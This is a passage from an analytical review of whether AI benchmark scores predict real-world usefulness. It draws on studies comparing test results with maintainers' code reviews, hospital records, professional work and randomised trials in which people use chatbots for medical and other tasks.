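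Li and colleagues go further and say that their benchmark reflects forecasting ability rather than general capability alone. Their own comparison gives little support for this. On three of the four leaderboards, the general index correlated more strongly with forecasting than CivWorldBench did, and on the fourth only three models had both scores. They also note that the parts of the benchmark about hidden facts hardly correlate with the general index. This shows that those parts measure something different, but not that what they measure helps with forecasting real events. CivWorldBench scores may well predict forecasting performance, but it remains unproven that they improve on predictions made from the general index alone.

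### When the criterion is another test

A sceptic could object that most of these criteria are themselves tests. The eight tasks used by Gevers and Daelemans are sets of questions with answer options, scored in the same way as the benchmarks, and GDPval is a benchmark. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that puzzles meant to measure intelligence fail to predict practical performance, but one of its practical tasks is OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice benchmark. On this view, the studies only add evidence that benchmarks correlate with one another. Similar formats might also exaggerate the agreement. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were the most predictable tasks because they most resemble the commonsense benchmarks.

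Such studies can still show whether a score carries over to anything beyond its own questions. If a commonsense benchmark can't predict which models will understand sarcasm in a multiple-choice test, there is little reason to trust it to predict which will understand sarcasm in a customer's email. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that in a similar but easier check, which uses held-out questions from the same benchmark, "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". They cite a contest between AI agents for industrial maintenance that ranked teams on both a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on planning and −0.13 for 13 teams on carrying out tasks, though the second figure is too uncertain to show more than a possible problem.

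The reply is sound, but a benchmark's failure to predict results on a task counts against the benchmark only if the task's own scores are reliable. CEI, one of the two tasks that the commonsense benchmarks couldn't predict at all, has 31 questions. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the ranking of models on CEI is probably very noisy. The benchmarks had some success with the two tasks that have the most questions, False Beliefs and Presupposition, so some of the apparent failures may come from tests with too few questions.

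The objection applies more strongly to the successes. A correlation of 0.67 with GDPval is a good reason to check the occupational tests against real work, but it can't replace that check. Models could do well on both because both consist of self-contained requests, yet differ greatly in how they handle requests with half the information missing.

### Criteria from hospitals, code editors and markets

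A few studies have checked benchmarks against data that was not created for testing. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA, a benchmark of questions from US medical licensing exams, with patient records from a large academic hospital. For each exam question, they found ten doctors' notes in which the assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the notes.

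| Model | MedQA accuracy (%) | Accuracy on patient records (%) | Level gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 43 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 24 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 21 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 25 |

The Spearman correlation between the models' MedQA scores and their results on the patient records is about zero. Three models adapted from Llama all beat Llama 3 on MedQA but did worse than it on the patient records.

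These results have limitations. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which is a different problem from giving a wrong one. MedQA also provides answer options, which the records lack. Matching cases by the correct answer is a rough method, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, because two patients with the same diagnosis can need very different reasoning. All seven models are now old. Still, the level gaps range from 6 to 43 points, so no single reduction in MedQA scores would have worked for all of them.

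*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten models by which code suggestions programmers accepted while working. An extension for a popular code editor showed programmers two suggestions from different models, and they could accept one or neither. The ranking, based on 11,604 choices by 1,642 people, had correlations between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.62, with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

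Coding benchmarks may still help predict real programming despite the low correlations. Five of the ten models had similar strength in the programmers' ranking, so their order is uncertain. The extension also asked models to fill gaps in existing code. Many chat models had not learned to do this, so Chi and colleagues used special prompts to work around the problem. Programmers typically chose within seven seconds, too soon to find out whether the code worked. *EDIT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real-world requests to change code, had somewhat higher correlations of 0.24 with the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot and 0.32 with SWE-bench. With only 17 models in each comparison, the true correlations could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong.

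Financial returns don't need a judge, but they can be so noisy that a well-made test is a better criterion. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models manage portfolios using live market data and found that the leaders on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) were not the best traders. But Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that two runs of the same model on past market data, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. In 91 runs of six models, the agents' decisions did no better than picking random stocks from the same sectors. If differences in returns are mostly luck, no benchmark can predict them, and a failure to do so is not evidence of a flaw in the benchmark.

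The clearest pattern by model family is in coding. *AgentLens* (2026) ranked eleven models by the quality of their work on long tasks in a code editor and compared these ranks with the models' ranks on Artificial Analysis's general index. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked between three and four places higher in the editor than on the index, which fits Epoch AI's finding that general scores underrate Claude models at software engineering. DeepSeek V4 Flash also ranked more than three places higher in the editor, but DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked about the same on both. A buyer could reasonably have adjusted the index upwards for both Claude models, but for only one of the two DeepSeek models.

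## Expert judgement of finished work

Researchers can ask professionals in the relevant field whether they would accept a model's finished work. They can learn more this way than from records of programmers accepting code suggestions in an editor, which rarely include the programmers' reasons. They can also give every model the same tasks. But experts are expensive and often disagree, so most studies of this kind are small.

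### What SWE-bench Verified asks of a model

The most detailed expert review started from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later resolved. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, merged the programmer's change. A model gets the report and the code from before that change, and writes its own fix. The fix passes if it makes a set of failing tests succeed without breaking other tests. The model never sees the tests.

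Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the benchmark's problems cover a narrow range of programming work. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes. Experienced engineers could complete about 90% of the problems in under an hour. They still considered the benchmark much more realistic than self-contained programming puzzles, because a model has to navigate a large existing codebase.

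### Four maintainers review the repairs

METR paid four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review fixes for 95 of the problems so that it could compare their decisions with the test results. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix, though the style may sometimes have revealed this. By METR's counts for each model, 265 of the AI-written fixes had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 appear to be failed fixes that the maintainers reviewed as a check.

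METR counted every fix that failed the tests as rejected, which makes sense only if the tests rarely fail good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had failed valid work on just one problem. This supports the assumption only modestly, because the 31 fixes were not a random sample.

Reviewers can also be inconsistent. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as the best rate that any author could expect, and adjusted the models' results accordingly:

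adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment doesn't change test scores, because all the human changes pass the tests.

This adjustment reduces METR's average level gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. The two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while the maintainers accepted fixes for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. But reviewers' consistency was measured on only 47 human changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, which is substantial either way.

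The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is as large as the average gap. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest fixes, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest's standards are higher or that reviewer was unusually strict.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. For instance, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though they would normally require them. More importantly, the models were disadvantaged by having only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change needs work usually gets comments and revises it. The study therefore measures the gap for first drafts, and METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

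### Why maintainers rejected the repairs

The maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each fix: it did not solve the reported problem, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written by the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed from one Claude model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

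METR also converted the results to time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

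GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. Because it is the only OpenAI model in the comparison, its drop may be specific to GPT-5 rather than typical of OpenAI's models. Several more OpenAI models would have to show the same weakness before it could count as a family difference. The Claude models also differ among themselves, with Claude Opus 4's horizon shrinking to about a ninth and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only to a half. The horizons are also rough, because most SWE-bench problems take people between a few minutes and an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range.

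### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests enforced details that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, works only if the fix includes a function called `get_annotation`, although a correct solution doesn't need one by that name.

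The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated eight months earlier.

The audit also strengthened the evidence that models had seen the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one case, it correctly recalled in its reasoning which version of Django had introduced a setting the tests required. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

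METR's maintainers rejected some fixes that had passed the tests, while OpenAI's engineers found tests that fail correct fixes. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests, so some of the fixes it counted as rejected could have been good work. If a model had written a working fix for all 82 flawed problems and maintainers would have accepted half of them, its raw acceptance rate would rise by about eight points, or 12 after the adjustment for inconsistent reviewers. The adjusted rise would close half of the 24-point gap.

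OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### FrontierCode: maintainers write the rules

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode to apply maintainers' standards without having a maintainer read every change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker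 scores zero, and any other solution is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Software checks many of the criteria. For example, it runs the project's tests and limits how much code the solution may touch. It also runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. A language model judges style and readability. On complex tasks, another language model adapts the tests to the names used in the solution, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

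One task is to write a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used its new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text either way, so the solution would have passed an ordinary test. It still fails a blocker, because if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, the warning will be split between two places.

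Each FrontierCode task's author tries to cheat the criteria with a deliberately bad solution, and checks that the criteria accept a correct solution unlike the author's own. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. They don't report how often its grades match the decision of a maintainer who reads a new solution, which METR measured for SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode therefore tests whether models satisfy rules written by experts, and those rules could miss things that the same experts would notice in review.

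Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. More of the requirements are unstated. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the model should fix both. The last column of the table gives the best straight-line prediction of the new score from the old one.

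| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) | Version 2.0, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 43.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 | 40.4 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 32.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 26.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 24.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 17.9 |
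| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 17.1 |

The eight models come from eight developers, and some drops are almost three times as large as others. Version 2.0 mostly magnifies differences that already appeared on version 1.1. One extra point on version 1.1 corresponds to about 2.5 points on version 2.0, and this rule predicts seven of the eight new scores to within 2.5 points. The unequal drops are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that some families cope much worse with realistic work.

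The exception is SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which scored eight points below the prediction and fell from third place to sixth. It may have been better prepared than its rivals for the older version, although one model's result can't establish that. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models also ran in different scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so some of the differences between developers' scores may come from the software around the model.

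### Comparing models with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks came from people with an average of 14 years' experience, and each has a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, made by a professional. Experts in the same occupation compare this product with the model's version, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good. By late 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals in quality.

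A blind comparison directly answers whether a client would be as happy with the model's work as with a person's. It is also noisy. Under30CEO, a business website, reports that GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and each grader finds it with probability p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

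p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A model whose work is really better on 30% of tasks would then win 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18, or about 37%, of its comparisons. Grading errors pull every result towards 50%. They flatter weak models and hide part of a strong model's lead, whereas inconsistent reviewers in METR's study lowered every model's acceptance rate.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

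In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21% of freelance projects, and Claude Fable completed about twice as many. Their scores on FrontierCode 2.0 are much closer together, at 49.1% for Fable, 45.5% for Opus and 42.8% for Astra. A buyer who relied on FrontierCode would have ranked the models sensibly but would not have known how far ahead Fable was on freelance projects. The developer's name would not have helped either, because the large difference is between two Claude models, while Opus and Astra are level.

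### Work with scattered information

A GDPval task supplies everything the model needs. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers the chip and AI industries, criticises GDPval for this because finding the relevant information is a large part of many jobs. Two benchmarks from 2026 include that search in their tasks.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from projects that would take several weeks. The information for them is spread across thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored highest but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources.

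The 3% depends heavily on the rule that a task counts only if the model meets every criterion. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A client who can correct a few omissions would find such a model quite useful, but one who needs a flawless result would not, so a single score can't measure its usefulness to both.

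SemiAnalysis published the second benchmark, GDPx, in November 2026. Under30CEO describes a model working in a simulated workplace for up to eight hours. In one finance task, it must search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

Opus 5.5 was best at trading and at chip and hardware design, Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra at materials science. These leads could reflect real differences between model families or chance differences between low scores. Safety filters also lowered some models' results in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal is as much a failure as a wrong answer for someone who needs the work done, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability.

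### Low scores and harder tasks

Task difficulty alone can produce a large difference between benchmark scores, so the difference between a 12% score on GDPx and an 80% score on an older benchmark can't be treated as the gap between tests and real work. Lu and colleagues reported results on the original version of FrontierCode for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively. The model, the grading method and the source of the tasks were the same throughout, so the 38-point fall came entirely from choosing harder tasks.

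As with rebuilt benchmarks, measuring a gap requires holding difficulty fixed. METR did this by having maintainers judge fixes that the tests had already graded. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index instead compare the model with a professional who did the same task. A hard task is hard for both, so a low score means the model falls short of a person. AA-Briefcase and GDPx show that current models fail at certain long projects, but without results on the same tasks in a tidier form, they can't show how much of the failure is due to the scattered information.

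Realistic tasks don't always produce low scores. The data company Snowflake built a benchmark from 65 changes that its engineers had merged, nearly all of them in a private codebase with 17 million lines of non-test code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. The tasks were real and the code was unlike that in public benchmarks, but automatic tests still graded the solutions. Together with METR's results, this suggests that how solutions are judged can matter more than where the tasks come from. The comparison is loose, since Opus 5 is much newer than any model METR studied and had three attempts at each task instead of one.

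### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers known for scepticism about AI forecasts, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). A good reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when software can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. It has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

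Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to do original AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The experiment covered only two research questions. It supports the existence of a chasm between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks, but it can't show whether the chasm is growing because it measured performance at only one point in time.

The same limitation applies to newer results from METR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set. One was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.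 On other tasks, progress remained exponential. The judgement tasks are new, so their results can't be compared with earlier ones.

The maintainers' reviews do allow a comparison over time, because all five models attempted the same problems. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not distinguishable from zero when METR included only the models that led at their release. The gap grew by more than 20 points a year for the Sphinx and pytest projects, but appeared to shrink by 12 points a year for scikit-learn.

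The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the acceptance rates and argued that they had not improved since early 2025. A single jump in late 2024 predicted the rates slightly better than a steady rise, with a squared error of 0.0117 against 0.0129. If the rates did stay flat, the gap widened as test scores rose. But the analysis covers only five models, and its author chose the position of the jump after looking at the data.

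In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent was 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates he compares these with are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours. He also finds that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than forecasts had implied.

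The difference in level is too large to dismiss. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take. An expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, but allowing for that would still leave a factor of three or four. The evidence for growth is weaker, because Naam compares real use with extrapolations. The longest horizon measured on METR's chart is four hours, for a model from early 2026. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would make progress look slower even among tasks of the same length.

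The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a growing gap. Its projects are open-ended and people judge the results, yet the best score rose by 39 points in 13 months, or 3.0 points a month. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, which software grades, rose by 57 points in eight months, or 7.1 points a month. The faster rise on the verifiable benchmark seems to favour Kapoor and colleagues.

Percentage points are a poor measure near the ends of a scale, though, because a model that starts from 2.5% has to improve a great deal before its score moves much. An alternative is the odds of success, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. The odds grew by about 38% a month on SWE-bench Pro and 29% a month on the Remote Labor Index. The remaining difference is small enough that the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or models' exposure to its solutions, could explain it. Models have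 probably improved somewhat faster on verifiable tasks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is also consistent with this, but the evidence is much stronger for a large and persistent gap than for a growing one.

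## Trials with people who use the models

Experts who judge finished work see only what a model produced by itself. In ordinary use, a person describes a problem, often incompletely, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A randomised trial measures what that person achieves. Researchers randomly assign people to do the same tasks with or without a model. If they also run the model alone on those tasks, they can tell how much of its ability people benefit from when they use it.

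### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. The conditions behind the scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

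Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. People in a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The three models also answered the same questions without a user, given the full text of each scenario.

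| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone (%) | Names one in conversation with a user (%) | Picks the right level of care, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had, so the level gap is at least 56 points for every model. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. With each model, fewer than 44.2% of people chose the right level of care, about the same as in the control group.

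The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap for naming conditions. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours responses that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The multiple-choice question about the level of care doesn't have this problem, and GPT-4o's gap there is still at least 20 points.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, people left out symptoms. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

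Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. When a chatbot named a relevant condition, at most about half of users included one in their final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

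The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models' results when tested alone gave little indication of which one helped people most. On its own, GPT-4o was 16 points better than Llama 3 at picking the right level of care, but users of both did about as well as the control group. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested alone and the best in conversation with users, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

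Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores could have predicted the users' results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the exam benchmark whose scores also failed to predict accuracy on hospital records. Scores on these questions barely correlated with users' results across models and scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

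The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to do so. The data date from August to October 2024. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Trials with people are slow, so many benchmarks use a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios. Simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for people. The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Their results only weakly predicted people's results on the level of care, and didn't predict people's results on naming conditions at all.

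Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for customer service in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles requests about flights and shop orders. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

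The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to supply all their details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. Prompting a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to them.

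Zhou and colleagues also asked the human customers whether the agent had succeeded. τ-bench checks this automatically by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. The customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the cases τ-bench marked as failures. In a third of the cases it marked as successes, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. This doesn't prove the automatic check wrong, because customers can't see the database, but it does make a τ-bench score a poor indicator of whether customers would be satisfied.

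*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and with several models playing the customer. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the model used. Compared with the human trials, the simulations understated the agent's success rate on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

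People talked to only one agent in Zhou and colleagues' trial, so it can't show whether simulated customers also change the ranking of agents. Testing this would require people to talk to agents from several families.

### Does a better model help its users more?

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, with and without a user, on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Participants answered the questions with help from one of the two models. Without a user, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. The difference was 9 points among users who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who first tried each question themselves.

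The gap between GPT-4o and Llama narrowed when people used the models. Users sometimes left out part of the question, so GPT-4o got some answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right. They also caught some of Llama's mistakes. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question when working alone and its accuracy with users was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been around 0.9 if working with a user made no difference.

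Part of the usual gap between benchmarks and users comes from the answer format. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy differed from their users' by 21 points on average. When they could write freely, the difference was 10 points.

Two models are too few to show how users' results rise with a model's ability. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, used thirteen models in each of two experiments and related people's results to the computing power used to train the models. Within a model family, benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, though the two are different measures. Both papers have the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) studied 300 professional translators working on short texts, and Merali (2025) studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Experts graded the work on a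 seven-point scale. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Change per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Translators: time taken | −12.3% | −20% to −5% |
| Translators: grade | +0.25 | +0.19 to +0.31 |
| Consultants, analysts and managers: time taken | −5.9% | −16% to +6% |
| Consultants, analysts and managers: grade on analysis and writing | −0.03 | −0.33 to +0.27 |
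| Models alone: grade on the same analysis and writing | +0.51 | +0.21 to +0.82 |

The translators worked faster and better with models that had used more compute. Slower translators gained more, cutting their time by 21.1% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for faster ones. In the second experiment, the models' own work improved with compute, but the work of the people using them did not. People working without AI averaged 3.52 on the analysis and writing tasks, and people with a model averaged about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong. The best models scored above 6 on their own, higher than the average for people using them.

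Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop there. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a grade of 5 or more doubled the payment, and someone with a strong model could often have earned that bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. Perhaps people couldn't tell that the model's version was better than their own, much as the chatbot users in the medical trial couldn't tell which suggestion was right.

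Merali's main estimate from the second experiment is that each year of progress in models cut the time taken by 8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15%. This estimate counts people who had no AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it mixes the effect of a newer model with the effect of having any model. The compute estimates leave those people out. This difference may explain why grades on the analysis and writing tasks rose with release date but not with compute.

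The results of an experiment on programming fall between Merali's two. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) had 243 programmers each work with one of seven models, through either a chat window or automatic code suggestions. Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but the gains weren't proportional to the differences in score. Their preferences did not correlate with how well they did, which is a reason to be cautious about rankings such as Copilot Arena's, which rely on the suggestions programmers accept.

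### The tasks people hand over

The researchers chose the tasks in all these experiments, but in ordinary use people decide what to give a model, based partly on what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe how people generalise from what they have seen as a "human generalisation function". It takes a question that a model got right or wrong and returns a person's belief about whether the model will get another question right.

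Researchers collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise about what a model can do, across 79 tasks from the MMLU and BIG-Bench benchmarks. People generalised in consistent ways, which software could learn to predict, but the models did not always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

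A fictional example shows how. Suppose a weak model can do 50 of 100 tasks and a strong one can do 80. The weak model's failures are obvious, so its user hands over only 40 easy tasks, and it gets 38 right. The strong model solves a difficult problem in front of its user, who concludes that it can do almost anything and hands over 90 tasks. It gets 72 right and 18 wrong. If a success is worth one point and a mistake costs c points, then

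value of the weak model = 38 − 2c

value of the strong model = 72 − 18c

The strong model is more useful until the penalty for a mistake exceeds about 2.1 points. Beyond that, the weak model is more useful because its user knows when not to rely on it. A benchmark would put the strong model 30 points ahead whatever the penalty, since it tests both models on all 100 tasks.

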